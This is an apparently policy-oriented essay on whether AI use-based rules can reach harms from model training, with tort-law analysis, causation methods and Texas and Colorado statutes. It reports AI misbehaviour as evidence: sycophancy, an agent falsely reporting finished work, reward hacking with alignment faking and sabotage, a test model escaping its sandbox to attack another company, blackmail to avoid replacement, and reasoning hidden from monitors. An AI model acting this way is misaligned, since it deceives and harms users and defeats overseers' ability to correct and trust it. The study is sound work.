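# Can rules on the use of AI reach harms that come from a model's training?

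## The dispute over use-based rules and the test that tort law offers

Use-based regulation of artificial intelligence places legal duties on the people who apply AI, or on particular applications of it, and places few on the companies that build the underlying models. Under such a rule, a bank that screens loan applicants with AI is responsible for the screening, whoever wrote the software. The approach has many supporters in the United States, and it suits harm that starts with a person, such as a fraudster who has a chatbot write the letters. Other harm can come from the way a company trained its model. A chatbot may flatter its users, or an automated assistant may lie about the work it has done, even though no user asked for either. It is not clear that a rule about use can reach such behaviour.

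In tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, courts have long distinguished a fault in a machine's design from the owner's foolish use of it. A drafter or a judge can use the same distinction to work out what a use-based rule covers and what it misses.

The International Center for Law & Economics' *Regulating the Tool or the Trouble* defines an AI model as the core software, which consists of numerical parameters, or weights, produced by training on large amounts of data. A system is the wider product around one or more models, including its interface and safeguards. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a product or service and offers it to others, and the user gives the instructions. One firm can fill two of these roles, as OpenAI does by training models and running ChatGPT.

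### Where a rule attaches

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) sort proposals for AI law by their trigger, the fact that makes a rule apply to someone.

Their example of a use-based trigger is House Bill 1709, which Texas legislators considered until March 2025. It would have applied whenever an AI system made a decision that materially affected a person's access to a job or to services such as banking, insurance and health care. Anyone using AI for such decisions would have had to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment. Most of the work would have fallen on businesses that used AI, though the bill also named developers and distributors.

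Model-based regulation applies to models that have a specified property. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. Their developers would have had to file safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid "critical harms", which meant mass casualties or damage above $500 million.

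Entity-based regulation applies to companies based on their characteristics. Ball and Ramakrishnan offer sample wording that covers any firm spending more than $1 billion a year on research into general-purpose AI, whatever models it trains.

The International Center for Law & Economics reviewed AI bills in the American states and found that most do not regulate how AI is built. The newest proposals lean toward doing so. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories. Two weeks later, Howell (2026) argued in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* that the risks in industries that apply AI matter as much as those of the most advanced models, and that developers should not have to manage them alone. This is a milder claim than advocates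 of use-based rules had been making.

### The case for regulating use

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a venture capital firm, has made the stronger claim most persistently. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025), written for the firm, starts with how the law has treated earlier technology. No single law governs how to build a computer, yet a person who commits a crime with one is liable. Someone who injures another person with a hammer is liable for the injury, and legislators have not written a code for hammers. The internet is a closer parallel. Its basic protocols for moving data, web pages and email carried no regulatory obligations, but people who used a website or a message to break the law were liable.

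Perault then argues that the sensible way to protect consumers is to fund prosecutors who understand AI, because fraud and discrimination are illegal whatever tool the offender uses. A statute about the mathematics inside a model would do nothing to stop fraud. It would also cost money to obey, and a large company can put dozens of lawyers on compliance while a startup cannot. That last point is probably true, though it also serves the interests of a16z, which invests in startups.

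Jeremy Howard, who runs the research company Answer.AI and helped invent the training method behind today's language models, gives a more technical version. His submission on the California bill, *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (Howard, 2024), likens a model to a word processor, a calculator or a web browser. The maker of a browser cannot guarantee that nobody will do harm with it. If the law holds the makers of such tools liable anyway, he argues, only firms with large legal departments will make them. Howard wanted rules for high-risk applications instead, in fields like health care and criminal justice.

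In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, published that June, Howard (2024) points out that a model's weights are a list of numbers, and that running the model on its own only turns numbers into other numbers. It affects nobody until someone connects the output to a chat window, a bank account or a network. Howard concludes that the law should apply to this step, which he calls deployment, and he counts a company privately running its own model as deployment too. This is much broader than Perault's idea of use, and it would cover a model that does damage before any customer has used it.

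There is also a political argument. While the California bill was pending, Dean Ball, who later co-wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, argued in Hyperdimensional's *The Political Economy of AI Regulation* that an agency with power over models will come under pressure from every group whose livelihood AI threatens. Ball imagines parents starting to teach their children at home with AI. Public schools lose pupils, the teachers' unions complain to legislators, and the legislators turn to the one agency that already regulates the models involved.

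Unlike these arguments, *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2026) deals directly with a model that misbehaves by itself. Dhar and Sedoc built DBOT, a group of cooperating AI programs that imitates the stock valuations of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran will give the same valuation of a company if asked twice in a day, but DBOT can give a different figure on each run. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7 per cent of the average. Dhar and Sedoc worked hard to remove this variation but could not. They conclude that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible, so regulators should decide for each use how much variation is tolerable and where the boundaries lie. For a companion chatbot, that might mean age checks, limits on the relationship and a way to spot users at risk.

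### The objection from training

By July 2025 Ball's emphasis had shifted. His paper with Ramakrishnan still rejects training compute as a trigger, on the ground that small models such as OpenAI's o1-mini had begun to beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding. But it also finds use-based rules inadequate, for two reasons.

One problem with use-based rules is that they can cover too much. Texas's bill defined "decision" so broadly that a small business advertising a job on social media might have needed an impact assessment, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

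The other, more fundamental reason is that deception and misalignment (conduct by a model that departs from what its developer and user intended) are likely to take hold during training, if they arise at all. They may appear only in use, but by then the properties behind them are "baked into the model". Users will generally be unable to detect those properties or deal with them competently, and may themselves be the victims. Ball and Ramakrishnan see little sense in a rule that places the duties on the same person the AI system could blackmail or defraud. Experiments had suggested that advanced models might deceive their developers to avoid having their goals trained away, but Ball and Ramakrishnan note that researchers disagreed about whether this predicted behaviour outside the laboratory.

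They locate the problem there because of how training works. A language model begins with random weights, the numbers that determine its output. The developer feeds in text, the model predicts the next word, and a program compares the prediction with the actual next word and adjusts the weights slightly so that the prediction would have been closer. Repeating this over a huge amount of text is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which is good at continuing a text in the same style. A base model can write like a flatterer or a strict auditor, depending on the text it is given, and no engineer can find the flattery by reading through the weights.

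Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights. The developer may supply examples of good answers or use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a human rater or an automatic check scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. This produces a trained disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way without being asked. The developer chooses the scoring method, and training reinforces whatever behaviour scores well. If raters prefer to hear that they are right, the model drifts towards sycophancy, which means agreeing with users or praising them at the expense of the truth. OpenAI had to withdraw an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 for this fault. If an automatic check accepts a confident report that a job is finished, the model becomes more likely to give such reports even when the job is unfinished. A small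 amount of fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour substantially. Howard describes a Chinese model, Qwen 2, that repeated its government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. Outside programmers retrained it for about 0.03 per cent of the original training time, and its answers on both subjects changed completely.

That example is evidence against calling a model's dispositions "baked" in. Anyone who holds a model's weights can alter its dispositions cheaply, so for freely downloadable models, the party best placed to fix a bad tendency may well be a deployer. But most people do not hold the weights of the models they use. The advocates of use-based rules concede this in a16z's *A Guide to Crafting a Liability Regime for AI*, which accepts that users cannot rewrite a model's weights or its interface.

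The evidence on detection is more mixed. Dhar and Sedoc noticed that an OpenAI model, supposedly corrected for sycophancy, had become more pessimistic about financial markets, apparently as a side effect of the correction. So a careful deployer can find a tilt that came with the model. But Dhar and Sedoc had a system they could run repeatedly and a human expert to compare it with, and a lonely person talking to a chatbot has neither. Ball and Ramakrishnan's objection is therefore convincing for that person but overstated for a competent business.

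### Defect and misuse

American product liability law recognises three kinds of defect. A circular saw with a spring-loaded guard over its blade can illustrate how they differ.

Suppose one saw leaves the factory with a cracked guard. Lawyers call this a manufacturing defect because the saw departs from its intended design. The maker is liable for injuries the defect causes, even if its quality control was excellent.

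Now suppose the guard on every saw sticks open once sawdust gets into the hinge. Each saw matches the drawings, but the drawings are faulty, so this is a design defect. In many American courts, the injured person has to show that the maker could have adopted a reasonable alternative design, such as a sealed hinge, at acceptable cost. The a16z guide recommends this balancing test for AI.

A saw can also be well made and sensibly designed but have a warning defect. This is the case if its manual does not mention that the blade may kick back in wet timber and an ordinary buyer would not have guessed it.

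Misuse concerns what the owner does. If a carpenter wedges the saw's guard open to work faster, the maker will argue in its defence that it did not intend the saw to be used that way. This defence can fail, because carpenters are known to do this and a court may decide that the maker should have foreseen it and designed for it. Somebody who throws the saw at a burglar has a weaker case against the maker, because that use is harder to foresee.

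Tort law complicates Perault's hammer example. If the head flies off during ordinary hammering, the injured carpenter can sue the manufacturer. There may be no hammer code, but a lot of tort law covers how hammers are made, and it applies once someone is hurt.

### Three cases

In the flattery case, a man in acute distress tells a chatbot that his colleagues are sending him coded messages. The chatbot agrees that the pattern is real and praises him for noticing it. This goes on for weeks, his delusions become more fixed, and he comes to harm. He wanted someone to talk to and may have asked whether he was right, but he did not ask the chatbot to agree with him regardless of the facts.

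In the deceiving-agent case, a company tells an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, to back up its customer records and check that the copy works. The agent runs into an error, skips the check and falsely reports that the whole job is done. The company discovers this on the day it needs the backup. Its instruction to the agent was clear and lawful.

The test-escape case has no user in the ordinary sense. A developer is testing an unreleased model inside a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep it off the open internet. The model escapes and breaks into a stranger's systems to find something that will help it pass the test. This happened in the summer of 2026, when models under test at OpenAI attacked the AI company Hugging Face. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the models in that summer's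 incidents had not yet been released to the public.

These cases fit poorly with a central proposal in a16z's guide, which is that courts should presume the user liable for "prompted outputs" unless the facts show that the provider was at fault. Every message in the flattery case answers a prompt, so the victim would be presumed liable. The guide allows exceptions where responsibility clearly lies with the developer, and its example is a developer who intentionally designs a product to commit wrongdoing. No developer sets out to feed delusions, but a claim for defective design has never required proof of intent. A saw maker can be liable for a guard that sticks without having meant it to. Read strictly, the presumption would protect developers more than the design-defect test that the same guide recommends. In the test-escape case, there is no outside user to presume liable.

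### What the comparison can show

The tort questions in these cases are fairly plain: whose choice created the danger, whether that party could have chosen something safer at acceptable cost, and whether any contributing conduct by the user was of a kind the maker should expect. "Regulate use" and "regulate models" are slogans about where to put duties that leave these questions out. If a trained disposition turns out to resemble the sticking guard, present in every copy and traceable to decisions the developer could have made differently, then a rule that puts duties only on deployers and users puts them on the wrong people.

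The resemblance has limits. A guard that sticks does so for every user, while a model may flatter one user and correct the next. There is also no engineering drawing that specifies a trained disposition, so it is debatable whether an unwanted disposition is a flaw in the design or a departure from it. And courts must first accept that a model is a product.

Even a clear finding of defect would not settle what a legislature should do, because liability and regulation work differently. Liability applies only after harm. It requires a victim, a lawsuit, proof of what caused the injury and a defendant who can pay, and it influences developers only through what they expect to lose in court. A regulatory duty to test a model or publish the results applies whether or not anyone has been hurt. The California bill combined the two, with safety plans in advance and damages afterwards. Ball and Ramakrishnan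 point out that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law, without any AI statute. They want regulation mainly to find dangerous properties before anyone is injured, which liability does badly. a16z calls rules about development a "bank shot" and prefers to wait for the harm and punish it, as most American law does.

Advocates of use-based rules therefore have a respectable answer to the objection about training. Statutes can govern use, and tort courts can deal with the makers of defective models. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* comes close to this position. It would have Congress take charge of model development and leave the states free to regulate use and hear tort claims. It would also require developers to disclose who built each base model, when it was released, what period its training data covers, its intended purpose, the languages it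 supports and its terms of use. A deployer could not learn from these disclosures that the model flatters people or misreports its work.

So in the flattery and deceiving-agent cases, addressing the harm would depend almost entirely on lawsuits, and a16z's guide would make those harder to win. The guide suggests caps on damages and a cut-off date for claims after a product's release, and a16z expects the presumption against users to let developers win many cases before fact-finding begins. Those early dismissals would matter a great deal in the flattery case, because the evidence of how the developer trained the chatbot is in the developer's own files.

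## Find out whether the behaviour came from training

The developer's files matter only if the training made a difference to what happened. Courts call this factual causation and ask whether the harm would have happened without what the victim complains about. A chatbot's harmful reply may come from the user's request, the deployer's instructions or the training. The deployer's instructions are usually in a system prompt, which is text that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user rarely sees.

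An investigator often can't tell from a transcript which of these causes produced the behaviour. The transcript in the flattery case would look much the same if the deployer's system prompt had told the chatbot to be supportive at all times. But the investigator can run the software again and change one thing at a time, which is impossible with most things that injure people.

### Rerunning the conversation

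The investigator first tests whether changing the model version changes how often the harmful reply appears. They take the log of the conversation up to the message just before the harmful reply, give it to the version the victim used and then to a different version, with the same system prompt and settings, and count the harmful replies from each. A model's answers vary from run to run, as Dhar and Sedoc's valuations did, so one run per version is not enough, but a few hundred would give a usable rate. Graders should not know which version wrote each reply.

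Next, the investigator returns to the victim's version and removes the deployer's instructions. If the flattery stops, it depended on those instructions. If it continues, the deployer did not cause it, though the deployer may have had a chance to suppress it. Companies do use instructions to suppress bad tendencies. Anthropic's June 2026 system card (a developer's published report on a model's tests) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5 described weaknesses, including some in child safety, that the company had largely dealt with by updating its chat service's system prompt while it worked on a fix in training. A test of the finished product alone could easily miss such a weakness.

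Finally, the investigator keeps the version and the instructions fixed and rewrites the user's messages. The man in the flattery case might have asked "Am I right?" The investigator tries "What else could explain this?", then a message from a worried friend describing the same events, then one that begs for agreement. If the chatbot validates the delusion only when someone begs for it, the request was the main cause.

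OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains real figures for the first two comparisons. OpenAI set several models to work as agents in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, web browsing and sales software. The tasks were deliberately ambiguous, but each could be completed safely. OpenAI ran each model with and without a confirmation policy, meaning instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user, and counted bad outcomes such as leaked data or unauthorised purchases. GPT-5.6 Sol is the older model.

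| Outcome and setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome, no policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any misaligned outcome, with policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction, no policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

With no policy in place, Sol's failure rate was 18.8 per cent and Astra's was 3.4 per cent, a gap that comes from the change of model. The policy more than halved Sol's failures but made little difference to Astra, which already had few. So how much the missing instructions mattered depends heavily on which model the deployer was using.

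Comparing a chatbot with its earlier version is convenient but can mislead. Suppose both versions flatter the man equally often. Both may do so because the developer trained them on the same kind of ratings, so the comparison shows only that the latest update did not cause the flattery. To test the training as a whole, the investigator needs to compare the chatbot with a model trained differently, or with a record of how people answer the same question.

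It also matters which company did the training. A deployer may have fine-tuned the model on its own data before offering it to the public. In that case the investigator has to compare the deployer's version with the developer's original before blaming either company.

### What happened to GPT-4o

The best-documented case of training that made a commercial chatbot flatter people is the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI began releasing it on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version. OpenAI said that, besides flattering people, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

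OpenAI published two explanations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it admitted to giving too much weight to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the mechanism. OpenAI scores answers with several reward signals at once, and the update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The update also changed how memory and newer data were handled. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

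Nobody at OpenAI had set out to make the model sycophantic, and OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy. The automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and released the update.

This comes close to the first comparison in the procedure. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and it is very unlikely that they all started asking for flattery on the same weekend. The company that trained the model also blamed its own training, and it had little reason to do so falsely. But neither explanation gives a rate of sycophantic replies before and after the update, so nobody can calculate from them how much of the flattery in April was new, though some of it surely predated the update.

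### Flattery in other models

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the older versions and the competitors were hardly neutral. The researchers gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for personal advice and counted how often a reply explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49 per cent more often than people did. One set of 2,000 posts came from a Reddit forum where strangers judge who is at fault in a quarrel. Readers had decided against the writer in every post, but the models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of them.

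Human readers of the same posts did not feel obliged to agree, so the wording cannot have forced the answer. The baseline problem arises here because 11 models from several developers leaned the same way, so swapping one for another might reveal little.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how the flattery affects people, which a victim has to prove separately. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, they compared sycophantic replies with replies that did not flatter. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot over eight exchanges. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right than the others and were about 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger when participants read about an imaginary quarrel. In a separate experiment, telling people that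 the advice came from an AI did not weaken the effect.

Participants also rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. OpenAI's thumbs-up signal probably picked up the same preference. But these experiments are only partial evidence for the flattery case, because they measured opinions and intentions after a short session about an ordinary quarrel and did not follow anyone with delusions over several weeks.

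### Narrow training with broad effects

Training can also produce behaviour that seems unrelated to what the developer was teaching. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on programming answers that contained security holes. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result now known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the effect did not arise when the training code was secure, or when the insecure code was given for an educational purpose, so fine-tuning in itself was not responsible.

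Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI reproduced and extended the effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They generated 6,000 questions in each of several fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and wrote a correct answer and two kinds of wrong answer to each. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on the different sets and gave every copy the same 44 unrelated prompts. The copies trained on wrong answers often gave illegal or malicious replies, while those trained on correct answers did not. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a copy trained on bad car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

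This is stronger evidence about cause than the GPT-4o update, because the researchers held everything fixed except the correctness of the training answers. Wang and colleagues also got the effect from reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each inaccurate answer and no examples to copy. They found an internal pattern that had become stronger in the models and linked it to a "toxic persona". Strengthening it artificially made an ordinary GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned copies behave better. About 200 harmless training examples were enough to remove the misalignment from a model trained on insecure code.

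It is less clear how often this happens by accident. Few companies would train a product on thousands of deliberately wrong answers. When Wang and colleagues used data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only in models that were already slightly misaligned or had become slightly incoherent. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for the likely source of the internal patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably cause misalignment, although fine-tuning on artificial question-and-answer pairs based on the same stories did.

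Reward hacking is closer to what can go wrong in commercial training. It means getting a high score without doing the task properly, for instance by writing a program that fools the automatic check. Wang and colleagues studied reward hacking on real coding tasks and found more deception and sabotage of oversight, but no broad misalignment. In November 2025, Anthropic reported worse behaviour. Its researchers taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from the company's real training process where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to pretend to agree with its developer's aims and to attempt sabotage, though the researchers had trained it to do neither.

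The deceiving-agent case looks a lot like reward hacking that has survived into a finished product.

The system cards of 2026 suggest that developers can reduce such behaviour considerably. OpenAI tested its models on coding tasks chosen to elicit false claims about what they had done or verified. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. When a search tool was broken, Sol failed to disclose the problem ten times as often. OpenAI ran both tests without the standard instructions that discourage deception in its products, so the differences come from the models themselves. Anthropic described Sonnet 5 as markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6.

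OpenAI also built a test relevant to the test-escape case. It gave the models extremely hard hacking exercises and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment. A well-behaved model should leave that target alone. Sol mounted a substantial attack on it in 55.4 per cent of runs at the highest setting, and Astra never did. Comparing versions works just as well here, even though there is no user's wording to vary.

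### Blackmail and the charge of contrivance

Ball and Ramakrishnan's talk of blackmail recalls experiments that Anthropic published in June 2025. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, giving each the job of handling email at a fictional company. The model could learn from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon. Anthropic did not instruct the model to blackmail anyone.

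In the main version, the deployer's instructions also gave the model a goal, to serve American interests, that clashed with the company's new direction. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs and GPT-4.1 did so in 80 per cent. When Anthropic removed the goal but kept the threat of replacement, Opus 4's rate fell only to 86 per cent, while GPT-4.1's dropped to about zero. So GPT-4.1's behaviour depended on the deployer's goal, which made only a small difference to Opus 4's. When both the goal and the threat were removed, none of the models resorted to blackmail.

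One fair objection is that the whole set-up is contrived. Anthropic's researchers rewrote the scenario repeatedly to make two of the company's own models misbehave, and removed the honest alternatives. At the time, they knew of no similar case in real use. A model might also treat an obviously artificial story as fiction and play along.

Anthropic has a partial answer to that last point. It asked Opus 4 to state, before acting, whether it was in a test or a real deployment. The model resorted to blackmail in 6.5 per cent of the runs where it said it was in a test, and in 55.1 per cent of those where it said the situation was real. If recognising a test changes the results at all, it seems to make the model look better. Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its output, so this evidence is suggestive at best.

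Later events provide a more convincing answer to the broader objection. The attack on Hugging Face was real. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) mentions another real incident, in which an AI agent published a personal attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In September 2026 Anthropic assessed the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", citing its uncertainty after recent incidents.

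But the objection still applies to the rates. Lynch and colleagues warn that they went looking for failures and tailored the scenarios to particular models, so their rates are only rough. A scenario like the blackmail test can establish that a disposition exists, but a court cannot learn from it how often the disposition appears in ordinary work, which a claimant needs to know.

Replaying ordinary work is better evidence. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of Sol, and its monitoring system raised about 53 per cent fewer flags for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. But the monitor relied on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Part of the drop could therefore come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed.

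### From a rate to one person's case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lawyer in the flattery case obtains 1,000 logged conversations with distressed users and reruns them on two versions of the chatbot. The new version, which the victim used, gives harmful validation in 120 of the conversations, and the old version does so in 30. If the developer had kept the old version, 90 fewer of these conversations would have been harmful.

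The attributable fraction is the share of the harmful cases that would disappear without the suspected cause:

(12 − 3) / 12 = 9 / 12 = 75 per cent

If one of the 120 harmful conversations is picked at random, there is at least a 75 per cent chance that the old version would not have given the harmful reply. The chance could be higher, because the old version's 30 failures may not all have occurred in the same conversations as the new version's. The fraction is the same for Sol's false claims about its coding work, because Sol made them at four times Astra's rate.

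In an ordinary American civil case, the claimant has to show that a claim is more likely than not to be true, meaning a probability above 50 per cent. The attributable fraction passes 50 per cent exactly when the suspected cause more than doubles the rate. If the new version had failed in 6 per cent of conversations, the fraction would be (6 − 3) / 6, or exactly 50 per cent, which is not quite enough.

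The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied this reasoning in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* in 1995, after the Supreme Court sent the case back. Two families blamed Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness, for their children's limb defects. Such defects occur in about one birth in a thousand without the drug. The court held that the families had to show that the defects occurred in more than two births in a thousand when mothers took it. Their experts could not show this, and the families lost. The court accepted that a smaller increase might be enough when combined with other evidence about the particular child.

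That exception matters because a rate for the whole group can hide large differences between users. Suppose, with the same invented totals, that 200 of the 1,000 users begged the chatbot to agree with them, and that each version gave in to 30 of them. Among the other 800, the new version failed 90 times and the old version never did. The overall fraction is still 75 per cent. But the comparison doesn't help a user who begged, because both versions failed equally often with such users, while for a user who didn't beg it is as strong as the evidence could be, because the old version never failed with those users.

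In a drug case, the court has to guess which group the claimant belongs to, because nobody can repeat a pregnancy without the drug. With a chatbot, the lawyer can rerun the victim's own conversation. If the new version validates the delusion in 160 of 200 runs and the old version in 20 (again, invented numbers), the fraction is 87.5 per cent, and it applies to this man's conversation rather than the average user's. It seems odd to rely on group statistics when this is possible. But the rerun is possible only if someone has kept the logs, the system prompt and both versions of the model, and the developer usually controls at least the two versions.

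Even a perfect rerun can show only where the reply came from. The victim must still show that the reply contributed to his injury, since he was already in distress before the chat and might have come to harm anyway. Suppose there is a 75 per cent chance that training caused the validation and a 60 per cent chance that the validation then caused the harm. If the two questions are independent, the chance that training caused the harm is 45 per cent, which is below the legal threshold. A defence expert might do this multiplication, though juries rarely do.

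### When several causes are needed

The fractions for different causes do not have to add up to 100 per cent. In the workplace tests, replacing Sol with Astra removed about 82 per cent of the misaligned outcomes when there was no confirmation policy, and adding the policy to Sol removed about 57 per cent. These add up to 139 per cent because many of the failures occurred only when a careless model was combined with missing instructions, so fixing either would have prevented them. Both are factual causes of the same harm, and the calculation cannot determine each company's share of the blame.

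Long conversations are harder to test. A chatbot may respond sensibly when the man first mentions coded messages and validate him only after weeks of talk. Testing it with single questions would not reveal this. OpenAI admitted in its first explanation of the GPT-4o update that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. It later said that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a general effect.

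The investigator can cut the log at different points, say after 5, 50 and 500 messages, and compare the versions at each. But by message 500, the log is full of the new version's agreement. The old version, given this log, will tend to continue in the same style because it was pretrained to continue text. Suppose that the new version validates the delusion in 40 per cent of runs from that point and the old version in 30 per cent. The attributable fraction is only 25 per cent, but the old version might never have produced such a log.

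An investigator can instead have each version hold the whole conversation from the beginning, with another program playing the user. OpenAI now tests its models this way for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, so that the conversation can develop in response to the model's answers. In the invented case, this might give 40 per cent for the new version and 8 per cent for the old, which would make the fraction 80 per cent. However, the simulated user only imitates the victim, and the developer's lawyers will point this out. An investigator should report both results, because the fixed log probably understates the effect of training, while the simulation could overstate or understate it.

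The developer may also argue that the user chose how long to talk to the chatbot. That is partly true, but participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them, so the weeks of conversation may be partly a result of the training.

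## Read the rule to see whom it binds and what triggers it

Even if an investigator shows that training caused the flattery or the false report, a statute may not cover it. Coverage depends on the words that create a duty or a ban, and a statute's title is a poor guide to them. Texas's 2025 AI law describes its subject as "the use of artificial intelligence systems", but most of its bans also bind the companies that develop those systems.

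### Four checks

The reach of a use-based rule depends on who owes the duty, what event triggers it, what mental state it requires and when it applies. A speed limit, for example, binds the driver, and the trigger is going faster than the posted figure. It requires no particular mental state, so a driver with a faulty speedometer has still broken the law. It applies only on the road, so it doesn't bind a car maker that runs an engine at full power in a factory.

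A statute's definitions usually determine who owes the duty, and they may define common words in unexpected ways. In Colorado, for instance, a "developer" can be a company that sells a hiring tool, even if another company trained the tool's model.

A legislature can choose what triggers a rule separately from whom the rule binds. For example, a loan decision can trigger a duty that falls on the company that wrote the software. People who argue about "regulating use" often miss this and assume that a rule triggered by a use must bind the user.

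Mental state means what the person must have intended or known. Some rules require intent and others require knowledge. Negligence rules compare the person's conduct with what a reasonable person would have done, and strict rules apply regardless of mental state. The mental state requirement often decides cases about trained dispositions, because the developer usually did not want them, as with the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o.

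Timing includes the date the statute takes effect and the stage in a product's life when the duty begins. A duty that begins at release does not apply to a model still in testing.

### Texas and the requirement of intent

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (House Bill 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its section on manipulation forbids anyone to either develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims to incite or encourage" self-harm, harm to others or crime.

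The flattery case fails on mental state because nobody aimed to injure the man with delusions. The developer trained the chatbot on signals of approval, and the chatbot learned to agree with people, including him. Even a developer that learned of the problem and left the chatbot running for another month would have a defence, because knowing that harm may follow is different from aiming at it. Tort law sometimes treats near-certain knowledge as intent, but the rule's use of "aims" makes that argument harder here.

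Neither the Act's statement of purpose nor its definition of AI would help a claimant much. Under the statement of purpose, courts are to read the Act broadly and to protect people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". But courts use a purpose clause to choose between two meanings of an unclear word, and "intentionally" is fairly clear. The definition of AI includes systems with an "implicit" objective, so a claimant's lawyer might argue that a model trained on approval has the implicit objective of pleasing people. Pleasing people is a different objective from inciting them to hurt themselves.

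Much of the Act depends on intent. The ban on discrimination requires it, and unequal results alone are not enough to prove it. The ban on infringing constitutional rights applies only where infringement was the developer's or deployer's "sole intent". One clear exception is government agencies' duty to tell consumers that they are dealing with AI, which applies regardless of intent.

Enforcement is also lenient. Only the attorney general can enforce the chapter, apart from some sanctions by licensing agencies, and must first give the offender 60 days to fix the violation. OpenAI began restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o four days after it began releasing the faulty one, so a developer that acted as quickly could often fix a curable violation in time. A company also escapes liability if it finds a violation through its own testing, which gives it a reason to test. After a complaint, the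 attorney general can demand a description of the training data, the performance measures and the known limitations. The Act could therefore give a public official evidence about training, even if no penalty followed.

The Texas approach has a reasonable defence. Requiring intent separates a company that builds a machine to drive people to suicide from one that makes a mistake, and tort law can deal with mistakes. But a disposition that a model acquires in training is nearly always a mistake in this sense, so the ban misses almost all such dispositions.

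### Rules about consequential decisions

Texas's first attempt, House Bill 1709, was very different. AGORA, an archive of AI legislation, lists it as the *Texas Responsible AI Governance Act*, the title that House Bill 149 later took, so commentary on "the Texas Act" could refer to either bill. Ball and Ramakrishnan used the earlier bill as their example of a use-based trigger. It placed most of its duties on businesses that used AI to decide who gets a job, a loan or a similar service.

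Colorado passed a law of this kind in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the change to fears of overregulation and notes that the new law drops the requirement for impact assessments. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) reports that it also drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The new law should apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027. A pending lawsuit by the company x.AI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

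The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers technology that processes personal data and produces output that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The decision must concern education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care or essential government services.

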